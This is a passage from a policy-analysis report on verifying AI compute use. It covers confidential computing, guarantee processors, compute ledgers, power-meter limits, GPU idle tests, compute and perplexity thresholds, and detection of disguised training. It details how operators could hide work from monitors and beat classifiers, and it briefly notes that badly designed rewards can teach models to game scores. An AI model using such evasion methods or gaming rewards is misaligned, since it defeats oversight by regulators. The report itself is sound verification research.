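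Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, shows how much this gap matters. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, is the general term for protected areas of this kind.) An operator could run approved software in one virtual machine, with valid attestation, and start a second one that nobody monitors. If a site had 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second, and used 1% of that capacity for undeclared work, that work would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than four months. A treaty proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, sets its strict threshold at 10^24 FLOP.

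The approved virtual machine has gaps too. Its measurement covers what it loaded at launch, and someone who broke into its operating system later could change files or settings. The measurement can also be incomplete. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits, in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, stressed incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, reduces the problem with a small program that, before anything else runs, enforces a fixed configuration and collects the GPU's attestation. This is a reasonable fix for ordinary mistakes but seems less certain to stop an operator who deliberately looks for gaps.

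Firmware could avoid the problem of the second virtual machine because it serves the whole chip. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors that run firmware, and one of them, the GSP, has access to everything in the GPU. It is less clear which processor should host a monitor. Asad and Grunseid attribute the extra delay per launch to an encrypted route through the GSP, but Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver. They suspect that another processor, SEC2, helps to protect launches, but they could not confirm this because Nvidia keeps the user-space driver closed. Nvidia could settle the question, and it would have to sign any such monitor before anyone could install it.

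That dependence on Nvidia may be acceptable to an American regulator, but it is much less so between the United States and China. Anyone who can certify keys on a chipmaker's behalf could in principle produce valid reports for chips that do not exist. Nvidia's security model also does not cover sophisticated physical attacks on the chip, which a state with its own data centres could attempt.

### Encryption that hides the work from a monitor

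Confidential mode protects a tenant from its cloud provider. Gu and colleagues say it has to withstand an attacker who may control the host's operating system and hypervisor and can intercept traffic between the host and GPU. A provider that monitors its tenants fits this description almost exactly, so the better the mode works, the less the provider can see.

Gu and colleagues measured part of this effect by trying to read every control register of an H100 from the host, about 4.2 million reads in all. About 333,000 reads returned a value other than zero or an error with confidential mode off, but only 1,042 did with it on. Data and most commands also crossed the connection encrypted, although some metadata remained readable, including the state of certain command queues, and the timing of some transfers hinted at their size. A provider might learn a little about its tenants from this information,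 but Gu and colleagues consider it a set of leaks, which they reported to Nvidia and recommended closing. A monitor that relied on these leaks could stop working with the next update.

The mode also hides activity from tools inside the boundary. Nvidia disables the profiling of GPU programs and the usual precise timing functions because such measurements can reveal secrets. The provider can still stop a job, since the mode does not guarantee that the GPU stays available.

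The best solution to the privacy problem is to put the monitor inside the protected boundary and have it report only facts that both sides have agreed on. Gloria Z suggests software that records the computing resources each inference run uses and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident log. The same software could pass every prompt through a safety filter. An auditor would use attestation to check that this exact software was running, without needing to read any prompts. O'Gara and colleagues similarly aim to report facts such as the amount of compute or the data used in training, but they still list privacy as an open challenge.

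Part of this already exists commercially. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have published designs for private AI services in which the user's device checks an attestation before sending any data. An auditor could perform much the same check, but would also need to read the source code and confirm that it produces the software named in the attestation. AI companies may resist this because the code that runs a frontier model contains trade secrets. The second virtual machine also remains a problem, since software can report only on the work it handles.

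### The cost of confidential mode

Operators will be more willing to accept attested, encrypted computing if it is cheap. Asad and Grunseid compared the same server with confidential mode on and off, using up to eight B200s. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they publish the unfavourable results too:

| Work | Loss of speed |
| --- | --- |
| Inference on one GPU, with adapted software and full graphs | under 1% |
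| Inference on four GPUs, well configured | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | about 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large penalty with standard software comes from the GPU waiting while each new token travels back to the host. A software change removes most of this penalty. The result for eight GPUs is for fairly long answers of 2,048 tokens. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss was about 14%. The training figure leaves out one of the three runs, which used the less precise FP8 number format and took 24% longer. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 4–8% for the H100, which shrank with more simultaneous requests or longer inputs.

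This overhead looks tolerable for inference. It is less clear whether it would be tolerable for training, because Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, and large training runs connect thousands. With GPUDirect RDMA blocked, traffic between servers would have to take the slower, encrypted route through the host, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this would add.

### A guarantee processor at the chip's edge

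*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a different approach, called flexHEG, which leaves the AI chip unchanged and controls everything that enters or leaves it. Each AI chip, or a small group of them, would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a much simpler chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would have access to all information and instructions going to and from the AI chip, and to some of the chip's internal state. It could check on the spot whether the work complied with a rule, and send out only a signed statement that it did.

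In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, the guarantee processor sits on the only path into the chip. This would satisfy several of the premises. All work from the host, the network and the drives would have to pass through the interlock, whichever virtual machine it came from. The interlock could hold the encryption keys, so encryption would no longer hide the work from it. It would still miss launches that the GPU made internally, but the code for those launches would have had to pass through it first. The verifier also would not have to trust the AI chip's own reports, which is why the design appeals to states that distrust each other's suppliers.

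They would have to trust the guarantee processor instead. Petrie and Aarne therefore want its design to be open source, so that inspectors can compare random samples with the published plans. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result. Parties named in advance, which could be several governments, would have to approve changes to the rules.

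The enclosure has to stop the operator from cutting the guarantee processor out of the circuit. For monitoring alone, tampering only needs to leave visible traces, provided someone inspects the hardware. If the design must also control future use, the enclosure has to disable the chip when somebody opens it. Comparable enclosures exist for small security devices, and as of April 2025, four such products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it needs so much cooling. A B200, for example, gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne concede that state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

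How much a guarantee processor would slow the chip down is an open question. Ansari writes that the published literature has not yet addressed the cost of passing all of a chip's traffic through one. Petrie and Aarne did make a rough estimate for part of the job, encryption. They assume about 75 operations per byte and compare the total with what an H100 can do in a second:

- Traffic between the host and the GPU, at 128 GB per second, would need about 0.5% of the chip's computing power.
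- Traffic between GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, at 900 GB per second, would need about 3%.
- Traffic between the GPU and its own memory, at 3,000 GB per second, would need about 11%.

By one rule of thumb, developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary conditions, 5% where regulation requires it and 20% with strong high-level support. Encrypting the NVLink traffic might already raise costs beyond the 1–2% limit, although dedicated circuits could reduce the increase.

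Nvidia has since added NVLink encryption to its Blackwell GPUs, which allows a partial check on the estimate. Asad and Grunseid found that the encryption reduced bandwidth by 10–18%, depending on the type of transfer, and made small messages between GPUs take about four times as long. The effect on whole workloads was smaller because GPUs spend only part of their time communicating. These measurements don't include the time to inspect the traffic, which is the guarantee processor's main task. Petrie and Aarne expect the processor to need a small fraction of the AI chip's power, about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's if it repeats the work of one of that chip's 192 main compute units.

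### Readiness

Ansari also rated the 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale based on technology readiness levels, a common measure of engineering maturity that runs from 1 to 9. Some mechanisms appear more than once because an easy version is further along than a robust one:

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verifying claims | Enforcing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployable now (levels 7–9) | Cloud usage records; classifying workloads of cooperative customers; power meters; trade data on chips | Physical inspection | Closing cloud accounts; export controls; duties to report large training runs |
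| Near term (4–6) | Classifying workloads despite evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; locating chips by signal delay; chip registries | Attestation with existing commercial hardware | Limits on cluster size from outside the chip; controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Needs research and development (2–3) | FLOP counters on the chip | Attestation of whole workloads; proof of training; flexHEG; attestation that withstands a state | Off-switches in the chip; remote disablement; licences that hardware enforces |
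| Speculative (1) | None | Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically | Networking limits built into the chip; remote disablement that states would accept |

Ansari then matched the mechanisms to the settings where they might be useful. Domestic regulators can do a lot with the tools in the top two rows. The mechanisms best suited to a treaty among many states include flexHEG, FLOP counters and proof of training, which all still need research. The main exception is physical inspection, which is useful for a treaty and available now.

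The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of the literature, not a survey of engineers, and at least one needs updating. Ansari gave attesting whole workloads a lower rating partly because Nvidia's confidential mode worked on only one GPU at a time. Asad and Grunseid have since run it on eight, which is still far fewer than a frontier training run uses.

For mechanisms on the chip, Ansari adopts an earlier estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years until enough of the world's chips have them. Work that began in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, would then finish between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari worries that this may be too late, because governments can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects that leverage to erode between 2032 and 2036.

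Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a chipmaker starts work. Changing the designs would take one to four years, and new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones. They wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for this decade, and only a device added to existing chips could come close to that date. Their preferred candidate, a replacement for the network card, would sit on the route between servers, but launches from the server's own host would not pass through it.

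## Counting the compute that was used

A verifier may only want a number, such as how much computing a site's chips did in a month. This is less intrusive than asking what the work was for, and laws already set thresholds the number can be compared with. The obvious units are operations, chip-hours, clock cycles and energy, but they can lead to very different estimates of how much computing was done in the same month.

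### Four units

| Unit | What it measures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP | Arithmetic that the chip performs | The number format, and whether the work was any use |
| Chip-hours | How long chips were in use or reserved | How fast the chips are and how hard they worked |
| Clock cycles | How often the chip's clock ticked | How many operations the chip performed per tick, if any |
| Energy | Electricity used | How many operations each joule paid for |

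FLOP is the usual unit in law, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. One difficulty is that chips process shorter numbers faster. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, list the published peak speeds of Nvidia's A100. It can perform 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers with its general-purpose cores, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. The same chip can therefore perform 32 times as many operations per second in one format as in another, although the integer operations are not strictly FLOP.

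Another difficulty is that the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token counts only the arithmetic that training a model requires, whereas a meter on the chip would count everything the chip executed. That total would include crashed runs and intermediate results that the chip recalculated to save memory. A developer's honest estimate could therefore differ from an accurate meter reading for the same model.

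Chip-hours are easier to obtain, because cloud providers' billing records include them. But a reserved chip that is idle for an hour counts as much as a busy one, and an old chip counts as much as a new one unless the verifier applies weights. Even so, multiplying chip-hours by peak speed gives an upper limit on the computation performed.

Clock cycles also give an upper limit on the compute used. A chip needs clock cycles to do arithmetic and runs fewer of them when it slows down, but its clock can keep running while it is idle. At 1,410 MHz, the A100's published peak is about 221,000 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit integers.

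A verifier can measure energy use from outside the chip, but the energy used per operation varies widely. Kimpson and colleagues ran a matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Changing the format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5, and changing the data values changed it by a factor of 1.9. The location of the data hardly mattered for this task, though it probably would for work that uses memory more heavily. The supply voltage should add another factor of about 1.5, but this is an estimate from the physics of the chip. They could not measure the effect because the platform did not let them control the clock speed, which changes with the voltage.

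### Performance counters as meters

The most direct solution is to have the chip measure its own compute use. Ansari notes that H100s already contain counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on the chip's links. In principle, firmware could read the counters regularly and sign the totals, and extra circuitry could compare them with a limit. This would be the cheapest kind of on-chip meter because most of the hardware already exists. It could also handle the format problem by keeping a separate total for each format.

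However, the counters are only as reliable as the software that reads them. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware interfaces. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress such readings. Ansari therefore considers adapted counters the weakest of the proposed on-chip meters against a hostile operator. They might be good enough for a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative cloud providers, but not for verifying a treaty.

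### The ledger

An alternative to metering every operation is to account for the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart describe the procedure. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks that the register is correct, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. The sum is simple:

unexplained compute = total capacity − explained use

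Take a site with 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. In 30 days it has 7.2 million chip-hours, and its capacity is

10,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

If the operator can explain 95% of the chip-hours, the remaining 5% would be enough for 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed. Whether this is acceptable depends on the limit for an undeclared training run. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, the operator could leave up to 39% of the month's chip-hours unexplained. If it is 10^24 FLOP, the operator could leave only 3.9% unexplained, so the site would fail with 5%.

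The share of capacity that the declared jobs explain depends on the unit. Suppose the jobs ran at 40% of peak speed, which is normal. They still explain 95% of the capacity in chip-hours but only 38% in FLOP, and the remainder grows from 1.3 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of that difference is time the chips spent waiting for data, which the operator could not easily have used for anything else. A ledger in chip-hours counts this time as part of the declared job, so the verifier has to be confident that nothing else ran on the chip alongside that job.

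The ledger should also cover a period at least as long as a hidden training run could last. A site that leaves 5% of its compute unexplained every month accumulates 10^25 unexplained FLOP in less than eight months, so passing each monthly check would not prove much. For the same reason, the verifier has to add up the unexplained compute from all the sites that could work together. Scher and Thiergart expect cheaters to spread training over many places, and think that even sites with around 5,000 chips may need monitoring.

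AI companies already have much of the information for such a ledger. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all the compute it uses. Each entry would record the GPU-hours, chip type, user, model, data and kind of work, such as research or serving customers. The company would then convert the GPU-hours on different chips to a common scale and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic database is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. They argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat.

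Anthropic has published a small part of such an account. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the company analysed one week in July 2026 and found that 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work. Of the research compute that AI agents directed, 12% went to safety projects. These self-reported figures show how the company divided the compute it counted, but not whether it counted all of it.

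### How much work a power meter can miss

The operator writes the ledger, so a verifier will want to check the total independently, most naturally by measuring electricity. Kimpson's experiment with supply current tried to recognise training, whereas Kimpson, Baker and Graham ask how much computation could have taken place. They assume that the verifier has a perfect meter outside the chip and has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran, but that the operator controls everything else.

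The measure, called β, is the largest amount of hidden computation that the power readings cannot exclude, as a share of what the machine could do in the same period at peak speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.2, up to a fifth of that capacity could have been used for hidden computation.

The calculation starts with the total energy:

E = (r_declared × C_declared) + (r_hidden × C_hidden) + E_overhead

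Here C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation, and the overhead is the energy the chip uses regardless of the arithmetic, including leakage, cooling and idling. The meter measures only E. The verifier knows C_declared from the declaration, but knows the energy per operation and the overhead only as ranges. A reading is suspicious only if it exceeds the most energy the declared work could have used, so the verifier has to assume the top of both ranges. If the true values were lower, the difference could have powered hidden work.

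Hidden work also needs time on the chip. β is therefore the smaller of two limits:

- Energy limit: h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔE_overhead / (r_hidden × C_max)
- Time limit: (1 − h) × γ

In these formulas, h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and C_max is that capacity. The values r_high and r_low are the ends of the range for the declared work, r_hidden is the lowest energy use of hidden work, and ΔE_overhead is the width of the overhead range. γ is the peak speed of the hidden work's number format divided by that of the declared format. More declared work makes the energy used by hidden work easier to conceal but leaves less time for hidden work, so the worst case is at an intermediate value of h.

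Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100s. Declared work in a 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The idle chip drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending on what it had just been doing, and a margin for meter error widened this 33.3-watt range to 41.2 watts. To find how much energy hidden work uses, they kept the declared work and the ten-second period fixed and added increasing numbers of 8-bit operations. Energy use rose linearly, by about 0.53 picojoules per added operation. They used the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, 0.51.

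The A100's peak speed for 8-bit integers is twice that for 16-bit numbers, so γ is 2. The worst case comes when declared work uses 42% of capacity:

- Energy limit: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16
- Time limit: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

So β is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work. At this value, the meter alone does very little to limit hidden computation.

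The figure is deliberately pessimistic, since it combines the worst value of every quantity, and perhaps no real workload could reach them all at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment comparing pairs of runs with the same declared work and the same total energy, where one run in each pair also contained undeclared work. The undeclared work amounted to between 0.19 and 0.41 of the machine's capacity, and every run passed the energy test. The true worst case for the A100 is thus between 0.41 and 1.16.

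A verifier with more information can do much better. Each row in this table keeps everything from the rows above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
| --- | --- |
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as part of a real language model | 0.071 |
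| The overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The step to 0.34 is the largest in absolute terms, but nobody can take it yet. The verifier would have to know the operator's clock speed, because the voltage, and hence the energy use, depends on it. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves β at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna near the rack might pick up the clock, but no such method is ready. They also had to assume that the verifier's chips use nearly the same energy per operation as the operator's. Three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but chips from another manufacturer could differ enough to raise β from 0.34 to about 0.54.

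The step to 0.071 depends on an assumption about how much energy the cheater's operations use. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation came from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. When Kimpson and colleagues instead ran a layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, on real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, so the same spare energy could power only a fifth as many operations. This adjustment is sensible, but they tested only two configurations of one layer and do not claim that all useful work uses that much energy. A less demanding assumption is that hidden training would use a 16-bit format, since they do not consider 8-bit integers a viable way to train a frontier model. This alone lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66.

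For illustration, the site with 10,000 chips could hide about 1.1 × 10^25 operations a month at a β of 0.41, and about 1.5 × 10^24 at 0.059. The real figures could be quite different. The measurements were taken on single A100s using the chip's own energy counter, whereas an outside meter would also register cooling and power conversion, which makes the overhead less certain. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet extended the formula to a whole facility, where the operator can also choose how to divide work among the chips. Monitoring for longer would not help, because β is a share of capacity and the hidden total grows with time. Even at 0.059, the total would reach 10^25 in six and a half months.

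### Testing whether a GPU is free

Idle time in a ledger is hard to verify because there is no job to check. A verifier can test whether a chip is idle by giving it a task. Monfared and colleagues developed four such tests for when the verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU. The verifier sends a task containing fresh random numbers, then checks both the answer and the time it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should come late.

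- **Hash puzzle.** The GPU tries many inputs until one produces a hash below a given value. Luck plays a large part in how long this takes, so the verifier needs many samples.
- **Sequential puzzle.** The GPU squares large numbers again and again, and each step needs the result of the one before. The timing is much more regular.
- **Matrix puzzle.** The GPU multiplies matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. This occupies the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.
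- **Memory test.** The verifier fills most of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a hash that depends on it. If the data is no longer in the GPU's own memory, the answer takes longer.

The first two ran on a T4, a small older GPU, and the others on an H100. Language models running at the same time slowed the puzzles, and larger models generally slowed them more. The memory test gave the clearest result. With a 60 GB block of data on the H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory instead of the GPU's. When Monfared and colleagues ran a model with 72 billion parameters, it did not fit beside the block, so part of the block moved to the host and the delay appeared.

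All three puzzles run continuously, so they use extra power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test uses almost no extra power and barely slows other work, but it takes up 60 of the H100's 80 GB of memory. It is therefore impractical for a chip serving a large model but quite suitable for one that is supposed to be idle. A small model would still fit in the remaining 20 GB.

These results are promising but preliminary. Monfared and colleagues show that the timings differ, but they set no threshold for raising an alarm and give no rates of false alarms or missed cases. They describe the tests as heuristic indicators, not proof. Their hardware identification method can identify a GPU's model but not the individual GPU, so a correct answer shows only that some GPU of that model was free. A verifier would therefore probably have to test all the supposedly idle chips at the same time.

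### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act allows the threshold to be changed but has no formula for updating it automatically. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, ten times the speed of the example site. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

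At full speed, the example site would need 12 days to reach the EU's threshold and 116 days to reach the former American one. At 40% utilisation, it would need 29 and 289 days respectively.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that regulators will have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold.

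Anthropic revealed the opposite problem in December 2026, when its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. These included some that advanced the frontier, and many had used considerably less. The American rule would have missed these models if it had still been in force. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects AI to speed up the search for them. McCandlish said Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 since June, even though this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

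Some readers thought the disclosure undermined compute verification in general. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that if so little compute is enough, clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's claim was about most of the year's models, not all, and that the largest may well have used more. His correction is fair, but the worry remains, because better algorithms will probably let smaller clusters produce models that match today's largest.

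### Perplexity as an alternative

Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's proposal to measure the models themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. Lower values are better. On OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models. OpenAI as a company supports the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, where it calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

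Perplexity takes better algorithms into account, at least those that improve pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses most of what happens afterwards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists figures from Kaplan's post that show how much this can matter. The capability score comes from an index that Anthropic uses internally:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (log-perplexity) | Capability score |
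| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same perplexity but differ greatly in capability, largely because of reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards models for good results on practice tasks. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers want.

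Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not reflect advances outside pretraining, and that companies' figures are hard to compare because they test on different texts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. They would welcome a perplexity limit but consider other proposals better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes an employee of the evaluation organisation METR, speaking personally, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone because much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

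### Why keep counting compute

Compute is clearly becoming a worse measure of how capable a model is. Kaplan prefers a combination of capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors inside the companies. But all of these require the developer to admit the model exists and give someone access to it. Training a secret model still takes chips, time and electricity, which a verifier can look for without knowing anything about the model. McCandlish, too, regards compute as an important foundation of AI research.

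Better algorithms are therefore a reason to lower the thresholds and count more carefully, which will be difficult. At the example site, cutting the limit from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP reduces the acceptable remainder for one month from 39% to 3.9%. Even the most favourable power-meter result, 5.9%, would then be too high. The 6% error of Dean and Larsen's audited ledger would also be too high if it applied to the site's total capacity.

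Another option is to limit all the compute a company uses to make AI more capable, including its experiments, rather than focusing on single training runs. The company's total would then matter more than the size of any one run, and it would gain nothing by splitting a run into smaller pieces. Dean and Larsen give an example in which the share of compute used to make AI more capable falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%.

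Counting the compute used would require deciding which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would include everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety research and outside use of the models, so that companies can use the rest of their compute for these activities. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. If the boundaries proved too hard to judge, they would drop the exemption for safety research.

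## Telling training from inference

Rules that count some AI work and exempt the rest usually draw the line between training and inference. The EU's threshold and the former American one both apply to training compute. MIRI's treaty proposal would restrict or ban large training runs but allow inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that such rules work only if regulators can find out when training happens. The focus on training is partly historical. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), compute governance concentrated on training because, for a time, models got their capabilities from it.

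The most direct way to tell what a chip is doing is to read its code and data, but this would expose trade secrets. Researchers have therefore looked for physical traces, such as power draw or memory use, that indicate how a chip is being used without revealing the model.

### What training does to a chip

A forward pass computes a model's output from an input. Inference needs only forward passes, but training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Training then repeats these steps with new data.

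Training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can shift the extra energy around or train less, but cannot update the weights without it. However, a power meter does not measure energy per token, and a chip that processes three times as many tokens in inference may use just as much energy. The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic is not enough to identify training either. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them had a balance within the range typical of training. A detector therefore has to track how the readings change over time.

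During the short optimiser update, the chip reads and writes a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so it draws less current than in the passes before and after. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip makes training especially easy to recognise.

Training also has to keep gradients, the results of the backward pass, in memory, and usually some running averages for the optimiser. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the gradients alone would add 140 GB at 2 bytes each. But a busy inference service can also fill a chip's memory with its record of the conversations it is handling, so the amount of memory in use is weak evidence of training by itself.

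Large training runs also follow a regular cycle. Thousands of chips compute at the same time, then exchange their results and start the next round together, often about once a second. Power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange. Inference has no such shared cycle because requests arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this cycle in the simulated power draw of a whole data centre, using a method that tracks the cycle as it speeds up or slows down. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

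Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight disguises. Seven hid training in at most 24% of the five-minute windows. The most effective version of the eighth hid it in 73%, but a very small model trained this way needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. These results are encouraging because one meter could cover a whole site, but they depend on how realistic the simulation is. The researchers took the training part from published measurements but had to build the inference part without measured data to check it against. Some sites also smooth their power draw to protect the electricity grid, which would hide the rhythm from a meter outside. The verifier would then need a meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips.

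### Classifiers that learn what training looks like

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates of data transfer to and from the host. They took these readings once a second on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether a GPU was training.

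With 30 seconds of readings at a time, the classifier was right in 98.2% of cases. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4%, so a verifier may not need examples from every type of chip.

About half of the training runs were disguised. Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds improving the disguises and the classifier in turn, producing 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family at a time out of its examples. Detection averaged 95.2% for disguises designed without inside knowledge of the classifier, but was 43% and 87% for the two families designed with such knowledge. They describe the second case as a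 disaster scenario, in which a developer has in effect stolen the classifier from the regulator. Keeping the classifier secret would help, though a verifier probably should not rely on secrecy for years.

A second sensor also helps. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's power readings with those from a meter at the wall socket. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts with four of the disguises. The GPU's readings could not show this increase.

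An operator who controls the host could forge the GPU's readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe that the verifier would own. They clamped it around the power cable of a single H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other computation. The AI traces covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

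Gargiulo and Kulp also used a random forest, which sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Sampling more slowly, at about 38,000 samples a second, still gave 95% accuracy, because nearly all of the useful signal lies below 20 kHz.

They then recorded 680 more traces of training under four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise without including that disguise in its examples. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% under the fourth, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights, so the optimiser update is shorter and fainter in the trace. An extra rule that checks for the dip in current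 during the update raised detection of LoRA to at least 98%. This figure is probably optimistic, because Gargiulo and Kulp added the rule in response to that disguise. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they had kept out of its calibration.

Another important limitation is that the model only read text in all of their inference examples, whereas a commercial service also generates it. Generating text loads a chip differently from reading it because generation depends more on the speed of the chip's memory.

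### A check for undeclared work

Kimpson's experiment with supply current used the same kind of probe on the same type of GPU, but it tested whether the work looked like what the operator had declared, rather than whether it looked like training, as a classifier would. The declared work in this case was generating text, reading prompts and idling.

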